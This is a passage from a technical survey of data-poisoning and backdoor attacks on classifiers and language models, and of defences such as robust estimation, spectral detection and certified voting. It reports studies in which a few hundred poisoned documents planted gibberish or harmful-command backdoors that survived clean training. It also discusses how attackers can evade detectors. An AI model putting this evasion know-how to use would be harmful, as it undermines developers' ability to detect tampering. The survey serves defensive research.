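The first term appears when the replacements can come from a different distribution. For poison fractions up to about $1/\sqrt n$, or 1.4% of 5,000 points, Iverson and colleagues prove this with an attacker who fixes the distribution before seeing any data. For larger fractions, their proof uses an attacker who sees each point but decides about each one separately. Even against an attacker who sees the whole dataset, some estimator matches the total up to logarithmic factors. So for this problem, the extra harm comes from replacing points with draws from a chosen distribution instead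 of random replacements, and seeing the whole dataset adds at most logarithmic factors.

### Keeping the training data secret

Canonne and colleagues suggest that if oblivious attackers are weaker, keeping the training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning. Blanc and Valiant conclude nearly the opposite from their theorem, that "private data does *not* afford much more robustness than public data". The two statements differ mainly in whether the dataset is fixed. A defender with unlimited data can make up for publishing the dataset by subsampling, but secrecy might still help when the dataset is fixed, and the theorem's $n^4$ is too large to rule this out for any real training set.

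Deng and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker who sees the clean data and adds points to it can often make a method based on the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, select the wrong features. The same method succeeds against an attacker who can't see the data. A developer who runs this method unmodified therefore has a reason to hide the data, although *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* shows that subsampling from a larger dataset would also fix the problem.

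An attacker can learn roughly how clean features vary without seeing the clean data. For example, someone who wants to poison a bird classifier can download other photographs of birds and train a similar network on them to learn this. That is enough to choose a trigger strength below the detection threshold, or to design poison whose variance cancels the spike. Hiding the 4,750 clean images prevents only attacks that depend on chance properties of that sample, such as the direction in which its noise adds up.

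Subsampling relies on the attacker not knowing which points the algorithm will use, so the defender should select them at random after the dataset is final. Hiding this selection is usually much easier than hiding images that came from the public web.

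## Whether an accurate mean protects against a backdoor

Whether or not the attacker sees the clean data, the worst-case theorems bound the error in an average, such as the mean of the clean points, their covariance or a model's average loss. A backdoor only has to change a model's output on a few rare inputs, which it can do while all these averages stay almost exactly right.

An accurate mean protects a model that uses the training data only through the mean. One example is a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearer average. Its score is the dot product of the input with the difference between the two class averages, plus a constant. If poison moves one average by at most η, a trigger of length α perpendicular to the true difference changes the score by at most ηα. With an error of 0.23, the bound derived earlier for 5% poison and normal variance, a trigger of length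 5 changes the score by at most 1.15. If the class centres are 4 apart, an input at a class centre has a score of 8, so the trigger doesn't change its classification.

Most models use the data in other ways. Linear regression multiplies an average by the inverse of the covariance matrix, so it divides an error in that average along any direction by the variance in that direction. An error of 0.01 along a direction with variance 0.01 becomes a weight of 1. A small total error in the mean can therefore allow a large response to a trigger, especially in the low-variance directions that Flynn and colleagues found most damaging.

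### The average loss barely changes

If a backdoor changes a model's output only on a fraction p of inputs, it raises the average error by at most p. A guarantee that the average error has risen by at most 0.1 percentage points limits the rise on a group making up 1% of inputs to 10 percentage points, but gives no limit for a group making up less than 0.1% of inputs. Clean data usually contain no triggered inputs, so a bound on the average clean loss does not restrict the model's output on triggered inputs.

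Training also tends to protect average performance more than performance on rare inputs. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a model trained to minimise a smooth loss on data with a poison fraction ε. The poison shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, this shift raises it only in proportion to ε². The output on a triggered input is generally not at a minimum, so it changes in proportion to ε. Cutting the poison fraction tenfold therefore reduces the increase in clean loss a hundredfold, but reduces the change on triggered inputs only tenfold.

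The square law does not describe real language models well. In pretraining runs by Halder and colleagues, perplexity on clean text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) rose roughly as a non-integer power of the poison fraction, and that power changed with model size and during training. The researchers corrupted more of the data than a backdoor attacker would and did not measure attack success, so the runs show only that the average can be more sensitive than the smooth theory predicts.

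### 250 documents in up to 260 billion tokens

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training set grows. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

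The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured its success on 300 test prompts by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Text was noticeably degraded when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, so a 20-fold increase in clean data did not protect the larger models.

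Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further on a smaller dataset. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time after a trigger, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. By a formula fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples. They caution that other formulas might fit about as well.

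The number of poisoned documents needed depends on the training setup. Lowering the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16 raised the number from 20 to 90. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is weaker evidence that dataset size doesn't matter. The share of poisoned data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When more than half the data was poisoned, the model also showed the behaviour on inputs without the trigger.

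Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours and did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate test, they took a model with a language-switching backdoor and trained it to answer German questions in English, which reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern will hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. An attacker who knows how the defender will inspect them is at less of a disadvantage.

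### A backdoor that survived clean training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models to operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made a model issue a command that would download and run a script controlled by the attacker.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model in three further stages on only clean data: imitation of good answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One kind of trigger was a feature of ordinary file paths that could occur naturally on a target's computer. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in text the model reads.

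The table shows how often the finished models issued the harmful command, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Natural trigger, one attempt | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Planted trigger, one attempt | Planted trigger, at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

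The 92.7% figure means that for most prompts at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. The success rate for a single attempt was 50.9%. The attack still persisted through clean training. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

Ordinary evaluations would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned ones. On ordinary command-line prompts, the poisoned models issued the harmful command in 0.0% of attempts.

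The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poison. The results above used varied documents that stated the association between trigger and command in ordinary prose. When Hu and colleagues used the same share of imitation conversations instead, success in 32 attempts with the natural trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2% in the largest model. A model of poisoning that describes the attack only by its share of the data and the strength of a common shift could not predict this difference.

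This study does not confirm that a fixed number of documents is enough, because all the models trained on the same amount of text. It also used far more poison than Souly and colleagues did, with about 500,000 poisoned documents at the 0.1% rate. In single runs with the planted trigger, reducing the rate to 0.01% cut success in 32 attempts from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, success was 1.4%, a slight rise that Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. A backdoor that runs a harmful command therefore seems to need much more poison than one that produces gibberish, at least for this trigger and these model sizes.

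### What the two theories predict for a fixed number of points

Suppose the number of poisoned points stays at k while the total n grows, so ε = k/n. In the average-case model, the spike has strength of about $k\|\Delta\|^2/n$ and becomes visible above $\sqrt{d/n}$. A defender can therefore see it in the top eigenvalue only if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 > \frac{\sqrt{dn}}{k}.$$

The shortest visible shift grows like $n^{1/4}$. Meanwhile, the worst-case bound on the error of the mean is of order

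$$\sqrt{\frac dn}+\frac kn\sqrt{\log\frac nk},$$

which shrinks towards zero. The table gives figures for 250 poisoned points and 4,096 features, with a clean variance of 1 in every direction.

| Number of points | Shortest visible shift | Effect of that shift on the mean | Sampling error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16 | 0.004 | 0.064 |
| 100 million | 51 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |

As the dataset grows, the mean becomes more accurate and the spike becomes harder to see, but a backdoor can still work. In the earlier toy regression, with a million points, arbitrary clean labels and no penalty, a trigger of length 13 on the 250 poisoned points moves the mean by just 0.003. The trigger is also too short to produce a visible spike, even if the defender looks only at points with the attacker's label. The poisoned points are typically 65.3 from the centre and the clean ones 64, with a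 spread of about 0.7, so a length check would not separate them. Yet with a trigger of length 50 at test time, the attack succeeds 99% of the time. The longer trigger would make the test inputs unusually long, so a defender who checks inputs in use might notice it.

With 100 million points, a length check becomes a better simple test than the top eigenvalue. The top eigenvalue would still miss a shift of 50, but the poisoned points would be about 81 from the centre, so a length check would find them easily.

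This toy calculation is about Gaussian feature vectors, not the language models above. Neither pretraining study tested a spectral filter on its poisoned documents, so their results do not show whether one would have worked.

The toy regression also can't explain why the same number of documents worked at every scale, because the weight it gives the trigger shrinks as clean data is added. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, get closer by adding a learned feature. Their model has two Gaussian classes and a single neuron, whose output includes the square of one feature. The poison trains this squared feature to detect the trigger. If the poison makes up a small fraction π of one class and the trigger is perpendicular to the class difference, attack success approaches

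$$\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi\alpha^4}{4+\pi\alpha^4}\right),$$

where α is the trigger strength in clean standard deviations, and S is half the distance between the class centres in the same units. Without the squared feature, the final fraction becomes $\pi\alpha^2/(2+\pi\alpha^2)$. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², because the first-order change helps one class as much as it hurts the other.

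Suppose S is 1.5 in this formula, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%, and a class of a million points contains 250 poisoned ones. With the learned feature, the attack reaches 90% success with a trigger of strength 15, compared with 159 for the linear model. In a class of 100 million, the required strengths are 47 and about 1,590. The learned-feature triggers are just below the detection thresholds of 16 and 51, although a length check would catch the one of strength 47. Adding more poisoned points would make the attack easier to detect at the same success rate. Above about 330 points, the trigger needed for 90% success produces a visible spike at any dataset size.

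Seddik and Seddik present their result as a theoretical counterpart to Souly and colleagues' finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, but it explains only part of that finding. In the theory, if the dataset grows a hundredfold and the number of poisoned points stays fixed, the trigger must be about 3.2 times as strong, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the trigger the same. The theory also assumes that the learned feature already points along the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the feature's direction too, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. This makes the assumption reasonable for their neuron but does not establish it for a language model.

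### A single poisoned point

Under suitable assumptions, one poisoned point can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove this for an attacker who doesn't know the individual clean points. In the case of a linear classifier, the attacker knows the number of points n, a bound R on their length, a bound B on the size of the model's outputs, and the training method. The classifier minimises

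$$\tfrac12\|f\|^2+C\sum_i\max(0,\,1-y_i f\cdot x_i),$$

where f is the weight vector, $y_i$ is a label of 1 or −1, and C sets how much the data count relative to the penalty on large weights.

The attacker chooses a random direction, which in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to every clean point. Let τ bound the cosine of the angle between the poisoned point $x_p$ and any clean point. If the classifier had not yet learned the poisoned point, so that $f\cdot x_p<1$, that point would pull the weights in its own direction with strength Cr, where r is its length. The clean points could oppose this pull with a total strength of at most CnτR. At the minimum, this would give

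$$f\cdot x_p \ge C(r^2-n\tau R\,r).$$

If r is large enough, the right-hand side exceeds 1, which contradicts the assumption. The classifier must therefore have learned the poisoned point. Adding $B x_p$ to any clean input then raises its score by at least B, enough to give it the attacker's label.

The poisoned point must be slightly longer than nτR, so its required length grows with the dataset. For a million points in 4,096 dimensions, τ has to be about 0.09 to hold for all of them with 99% probability. The poisoned point must then be about 90,000 times as long as R, the bound on the length of the clean points, and any length check would find it. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection out of their analysis.

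The result is more worrying if the clean data have no variation in some direction, for example because one pixel is always black. The clean data then don't counteract the poison in that direction, so any length above $1/\sqrt C$ is enough to plant the backdoor. The poisoned and clean models give identical outputs on all clean inputs, so measuring clean accuracy can't distinguish them. With C = 1 and a million points, one poisoned point of length just over 1 moves the mean by about a millionth. The top eigenvalue doesn't reveal the poison either, but a defender who checks each feature separately would see a feature that is constant in all but one example.

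The independence from n also depends on how the loss is written. Peinemann and colleagues sum the losses over all points and keep C fixed. If a developer instead averages the losses and fixes the penalty λ, then C = 1/(λn), and the required length becomes $\sqrt{\lambda n}$. The attacker then again needs a longer point as the dataset grows, even in an unused direction.

For networks with several layers, the theorem also assumes that the layers are very wide and that training changes the initial weights by only a limited amount. In experiments on seven datasets, the attack worked with poisoned points much shorter than the theorem requires. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned point was no longer than the longest clean image, although the trigger added at test time was about four times that length. These experiments show that one poisoned point can plant a backdoor in practice, but they don't show that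 the attack would survive a defence.

### Protecting gradients or the worst group

A defender can use robust estimators to protect quantities more closely tied to a model's behaviour than the mean of its features. One is the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model. But Tran and colleagues found that robust optimisation did not reliably detect their backdoors. A simple calculation shows how a small error can matter.

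Bounding the error in the average gradient at each step doesn't by itself bound the final model's response to a trigger. Suppose a robust estimator keeps the average gradient within δ of its clean value at every step, and the clean loss has curvature h along the trigger's weight. If the attacker can always push the gradient by δ in the same direction, the weight settles δ/h away from its clean value. A gradient error of 0.001 shifts the weight by only 0.001 if the curvature is 1, but by 1 if the curvature is 0.001. If the clean data don't vary along the trigger, the curvature is zero and the weight keeps growing as long as the attacker can keep pushing.

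Experiments in federated learning, where a server combines updates from clients, offer some evidence that robust gradients can be useful even without a guarantee against backdoors. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes a way to combine updates that runs quickly in high dimensions and has a strong bound on the bias an attacker can cause. In experiments, it neutralised many existing poisoning attacks.

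*BackFed* (2025) found that medians and trimmed means did not effectively stop attackers who took part in many rounds, and that no robust aggregation method it tested reliably stopped attacks that optimised their triggers. Medians and trimmed means work coordinate by coordinate, so part of their failure may come from weak estimation in high dimensions. But better estimation might not prevent the attack described in *RoFL* (2021), in which a persistent attacker could slowly plant a backdoor on rare inputs even when the server strictly limited the size of every update. Honest clients seldom had data resembling those inputs, so their updates did little to oppose the attacker's.

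The defender could instead try to keep the loss low on the worst-performing group of inputs. This addresses the problem with averages, but it protects only groups for which the defender has correctly labelled examples. To include triggered inputs, the defender would need to know the trigger or guess a group that contains them. If the only triggered examples in the training set are poisoned, treating them as a group could help the attacker, since a model that hasn't learned the backdoor has a high loss on their false labels and training would put more weight on reducing it. Certified voting defences don't require the defender to name groups, because they bound how many poisoned points it takes to change an individual prediction.

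## Whether poison can be detected without assumptions about its form

Every detector described so far looks for something specific, such as a spike, a large shift or a group of near-duplicates. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is unavoidable because, without assumptions about the data, a trigger cannot be told apart from a natural feature. It concludes that no detector can find poison of every form.

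### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained classifier more likely to predict "cat". The altered pictures are fairly plausible, and an unpoisoned dataset could easily contain cats in hats.

An attacker may not need to change the training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and pasting a small tennis ball into another picture can be enough to make a network give it that label. Similarly, antlers in a CIFAR-10 image make networks more likely to predict "deer".

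Suppose an attacker adds 250 pictures of cats in hats to a dataset. Now suppose instead that 250 cat owners happen to upload the same pictures. The two datasets are identical, so a detector that uses only the data must return the same result for both, and one of those results is wrong. The earlier construction with two Gaussians used the same reasoning, but there the defender knew that the clean data were Gaussian, whereas nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

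Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every existing defence makes an assumption, often without stating it, and that each assumption suggests a way to defeat the defence:

- **Poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's features.** Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE rely on this, and a defence-aware attacker can violate it.
- **The trigger has a certain form,** such as a small patch. A hat doesn't fit most such descriptions.
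- **Poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data.** Poison with correct labels can break this assumption.
- **Features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy.** Certified voting defences depend on this to be useful, but real datasets also contain important features that only a few examples share.

The argument is correct, but it only rules out a detector that works on every dataset with no other information. A developer often knows who uploaded each picture or has some trusted pictures for comparison. A developer can also sometimes protect the model without detecting the poison, by limiting how much any 250 pictures influence it, whether an attacker or a cat owner supplied them.

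### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure strength by training many models on random subsets of the data. For a given feature, let $g(k)$ be the average output on examples with that feature, taken over models whose training subsets contained exactly $k$ other examples with it. The feature's strength is $g(k+1)-g(k)$, the effect of adding one more example with the feature.

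The reason for the assumption is that a successful backdoor must raise $g$ from a low value with no poisoned examples to a high value with all of them, so at some point adding one more must increase it substantially.

To find the strongest feature, they train 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image, they fit a linear formula that predicts a model's output on that image by adding up weights for the training images in that model's half. They then look for the group of $p$ images that most raise the model's output on one another, compared with the effect of images outside the group.

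Their theorem says that this group is exactly the poisoned set if the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature of the same size by more than

$$2\,p\,C\sqrt{e}\;n^{1/4},$$

where $n$ is the size of the training set, $e$ is the mean squared error of the linear formulas and $C$ is an unspecified constant. For 750 poisoned images among 50,000, with $C$ set to 1, the typical error of the formulas must be below about one 22,000th of the trigger's lead. The theorem also assumes that the defender knows $p$ and can solve an NP-hard search problem. In practice, Khaddaj and colleagues try several values of $p$ and search greedily, which the theorem does not cover.

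The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Across eight attacks, accuracy on triggered images was between 11% and 76% before the defence. Removing the highest-scoring images and retraining raised it to between 83% and 85%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 to 3 percentage points. A rival defence, which assumes that poison doesn't help on clean data, did better against six of the eight attacks. Its worst result, 71%, came against an attack that left the poisoned images correctly labelled.

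One experiment also shows how the strongest-feature assumption can fail. With 5% of the dataset poisoned, the random half used to train each model contained about 1,250 poisoned images. The models had already learned the trigger completely, so one more example made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training each model on 30% of the data instead fixed the problem. An attacker could try to cause this failure by adding more poison than the backdoor needs, so a defender would have to test several subset sizes.

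A backdoor can also work without being the strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that some other feature would then make a better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to single out the attacker's. This is a reasonable definition of what to look for, but a developer who removes the stronger natural feature still has a model with a working backdoor.

### A trigger that the attacker cannot choose

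Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, find a much weaker assumption that makes detection possible. They study a game in which the attacker alters a function directly, and the defender has to decide whether a particular input is the trigger:

1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class. All outputs are 0 or 1.
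2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the wrong output at $x^*$ but may differ from $f$ on at most a share η of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and must say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

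The only average-case ingredient is the random trigger in step 2. The attacker makes every other choice and is defence-aware.

Without that condition, the defender can face the same symmetry as in the example of the cats in hats. Take the class of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw the trigger $x^*$ before choosing $f$ could let $f$ output 1 at $x^*$ and let $f^*$ output 1 at some other random point. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at one point and an input unrelated to that point, and could only guess. Choosing $f$ first prevents this, because a random trigger is almost never the point where $f$ outputs 1.

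The defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the function class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of outputs. If the VC dimension is $V$, the best chance of winning is

$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(V\eta)\big),$$

where Θ hides constant factors. Reliable detection is therefore possible only if the altered function differs from the original on far less than a share $1/V$ of inputs.

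Poison can't be detected without assumptions about its form. Suppose every combination of outputs is possible on some set of $V$ inputs, and one combination is chosen at random. If the trigger is one of these inputs, changing its output alters only a fraction $1/V$ of the outputs and gives another random combination, which looks no more suspicious than the first.

When η is small enough, the defender can win by learning and voting. They draw a small batch of random inputs, label them with the function they received, and use a learning algorithm to predict the output at the suspicious input. A batch with fewer than about $1/(5\eta)$ inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one where $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so most batches contain only the original function's labels, and most predictions match what $f$ would output. The defender repeats this with many batches and rejects the input if most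 predictions disagree with the received function's output.

The proof relies on the trigger being random to bound the learner's error. A learner that is accurate on average can still be wrong on particular inputs, and an attacker free to choose would pick one of those.

For linear classifiers on 512 yes-or-no features, the VC dimension $V$ is 513. If the backdoor changes one input in a million, the proof shows that the defender's chance of error is at most about 0.8%. If it changes one in 10,000, the bound rises to 77%, which is worse than guessing. Large neural networks can have far higher VC dimensions, so for them this guarantee would cover only extremely rare changes.

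The general learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that if some efficient algorithm can learn the class, an efficient defence exists too. Sometimes defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and for uniformly random inputs the defender only needs to count the questions. About one input in a million reaches any given endpoint that is 20 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input therefore has less than a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more questions, so an input that does is suspicious.

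No efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers any computation of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose outputs look random. To make $f^*$, they remove the information needed to compute the output at $x^*$, store the opposite output for that input and obfuscate the result. The function changes on only one input, and an efficient defender can't do noticeably better than guessing.

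These results concern functions that an attacker alters directly. A data poisoner has to get a training algorithm to produce $f^*$, so the obfuscation result doesn't show that poisoning can create undetectable backdoors. The positive result doesn't automatically transfer to poisoning either, because a poisoner usually chooses the trigger, such as a grey pixel, and uses it on many inputs. Retraining on different data may also change the model on more inputs than the game allows.

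A defender who has only the model and no suspicious input to examine faces stronger limits. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* how a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in the random numbers of a network's first layer. The trainer can then change any input greatly while barely changing the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. Even unlimited computing time would hardly help a defender tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, because the two have almost the same probability distribution. The construction needs a first layer that compresses its input with a fixed random matrix, and again the attacker controls training, not just some of the data.

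### Voting instead of detecting

A certified voting defence leaves the poison in the training set and limits its influence. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into $k$ parts and train a separate network on each. The final prediction is the class with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part using only the image itself (here, the sum of its pixel values), so adding or removing one image changes one part and at most one vote.

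In the worst case, a changed vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up and reduces the margin by two. If the winner has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, the prediction is therefore safe against

$$\left\lfloor\frac{V_1-V_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

additions or removals, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the defender uses the smallest value over all the rivals.

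Suppose 50 networks classify a picture, with 31 votes for "bird", 13 for "plane" and 6 for other classes. Eight changed votes could at worst make it 23 to 21, and the prediction would still be "bird". Nine could make it 22 to 22. If ties go to the lower-numbered class and that class is "plane", the prediction would change, so the certificate is 8. Replacing an image counts as a removal and an addition, so the same prediction is safe against four replacements.

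If the training set is already poisoned but differs from the clean set by at most eight images, the certificate guarantees the same vote as training on the clean set would have given. The proof doesn't require the clean data to follow a particular distribution. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked items, which are not independent of one another. The only requirement is that poisoning one item can't affect more than one part.

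A triggered image is just another input, so the certificate guarantees that it gets the prediction networks trained on clean data would have made. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, this stops a backdoor only if the trigger wouldn't have worked without poisoned data. The certificate therefore wouldn't stop the tennis ball, which works even on networks trained on clean data.

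The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of additions or removals through which at least half of the test images stayed correctly classified.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
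| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

More parts allow larger margins but leave less data for each network. The defender would need at least 500 parts to certify a prediction against the 250 images added in Tran and colleagues' attack. Each part would have about 100 CIFAR-10 images, or ten per class, and the networks would have to agree almost unanimously, but most of them would be wrong with so little data.

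In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) suggest that no defence can do much better. They conjecture that if even the best learner needs $n$ clean examples to make an accurate prediction, any defence with $N$ training examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. With more poison than that, a random group of $n$ examples would usually contain some. Voting reaches this limit up to a constant factor, because it can split the data into $N/n$ parts of $n$ examples each. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for some simple problems, including classifying round Gaussian clouds.

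If the conjecture holds, improving voting means finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the certified sizes on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled them on traffic signs, at similar accuracy, just by training on more varied alterations of each image. More data should also increase the certified sizes proportionally, whereas in the language-model experiments extra clean data did not protect ordinary training.

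### Newer certificates

The strongest CIFAR-10 result reported in *Run-Off Election* (2023) for arbitrary additions and removals certifies 51% of test images against 18 changes, twice Levine and Feizi's median. It uses a strengthened version of Levine and Feizi's method with 50 parts.

An attacker who can only change labels is easier to resist, because the networks can safely learn features from all the unlabelled images. Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with 89% accuracy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) improves on this approach by calculating how many labels an attacker must change to flip each network's vote, whereas the older certificate assumes that one is always enough. If ten networks agree and each would take 50 changed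 labels to flip, an attacker needs at least 250 changes, but the older certificate guarantees safety against at most five. On CIFAR-10, the new method with 10 parts certified up to 26.5% more changed labels than the older certificate with 1,000 parts. The exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks, so ordinary networks need looser bounds.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models. A model can often phrase the same answer in many ways, so Ghitu and Wicker separately certify that an attacker can't make it produce a particular harmful output. If 50 models split 26 to 24 between two harmless words, one poisoned example could change the winner, but an attacker would need at least 17 poisoned examples to make a word with no votes win. Ghitu and Wicker certify an agent's choice of software tools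 against changes to up to 0.5% of its training data. In tests with real backdoors, voting reduced attack success from 40–48% to below 6%.

The computing power and data that voting defences need remain a serious obstacle. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that these defences can require a developer to train and store thousands of models and run all of them for each prediction. They may also need thousands of times as much data as a single classifier.

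A defender who assumes a limit on the size of the attacker's changes can use other certificates. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train models on random subsets of the data with added noise and average their predictions. Their certificates assume separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to each one's features and label, and the size of the trigger at test time. The attacker may alter existing examples but not add or delete any, so this attacker differs from Levine and Feizi's.

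### What RPP certifies

The guarantee for RPP, a 2026 detector by Lin and colleagues, covers finding poisoned examples rather than protecting predictions. The defender trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image several times, and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. A reliable trigger should keep the prediction steady, so RPP flags the images whose predictions change least. It sets the cutoff using a small set of images known to be clean.

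One guarantee is that RPP should flag at most about 6% of clean training images if the cutoff is the lowest 5% of scores among 100 trusted clean images. This needs no assumption about the poison, but the clean images under inspection must have the same distribution of scores as the trusted ones. On CIFAR-10, RPP flagged 5.9% to 29.6% of clean training images, depending on class balance. Chance differences between sets of 100 trusted images would account for only about two percentage points. The higher rates may arise because the preliminary model has trained on the images under inspection but not on the trusted ones. If training makes the model's predictions steadier on the images it has seen, clean training images will look suspicious.

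The other guarantee says that RPP will detect a poisoned image if the trigger's length is at least

$$\sigma\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\Big),$$

where σ is the size of the noise and $p$ is the probability that the model gives the attacker's class on the triggered image. $q$ is an upper bound on the probability of that class when the original image has noise but no trigger, and ζ is a bound on the score, which Lin and colleagues estimate by the cutoff.

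A long trigger can still escape detection, however. With σ = 1, $p$ = 0.99, ζ = 0.05 and $q$ = 0.5, the formula requires a length of about 1.6. Suppose the trigger has length 10 but stops working under even slight noise. It meets the theorem's conditions, including the assumption that noise lowers the probability of the attacker's class. But the predictions change a great deal under noise, so RPP classifies the image as clean. The inequality does show that if the prediction stays steady under noise, the trigger must be at least as long as the formula requires.

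Lin and colleagues' detection rates on CIFAR-10, 90.4% to 99.9% for triggers of length 0.8 or more, are therefore best read as experimental results. RPP also assumes that the preliminary model has already learned the backdoor, that there is only one trigger and one target class, and that the attacker can't contaminate the trusted images.

Lin and colleagues also tested RPP against attackers who knew how it worked. One used triggers shorter than 0.8 and poisoned 10% of the data to keep the backdoor effective. RPP caught 99.7% of this poison when the classes were balanced, but only 46.5% when one class was 200 times as large as the others. Another attacker made predictions less steady by leaving the correct labels on a fifth of the poisoned images and adding noise to their triggers. RPP caught 90.0% of this poison with balanced classes and 59.7% with the most unbalanced ones.

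### Where each defence puts its assumption

The defences differ in what they assume and in what happens when the assumption is false.

| Defence | Assumption mainly about | What must hold | If it doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case mean estimation | Clean data | The mean and variance stay stable after deletions | The estimate may be wrong |
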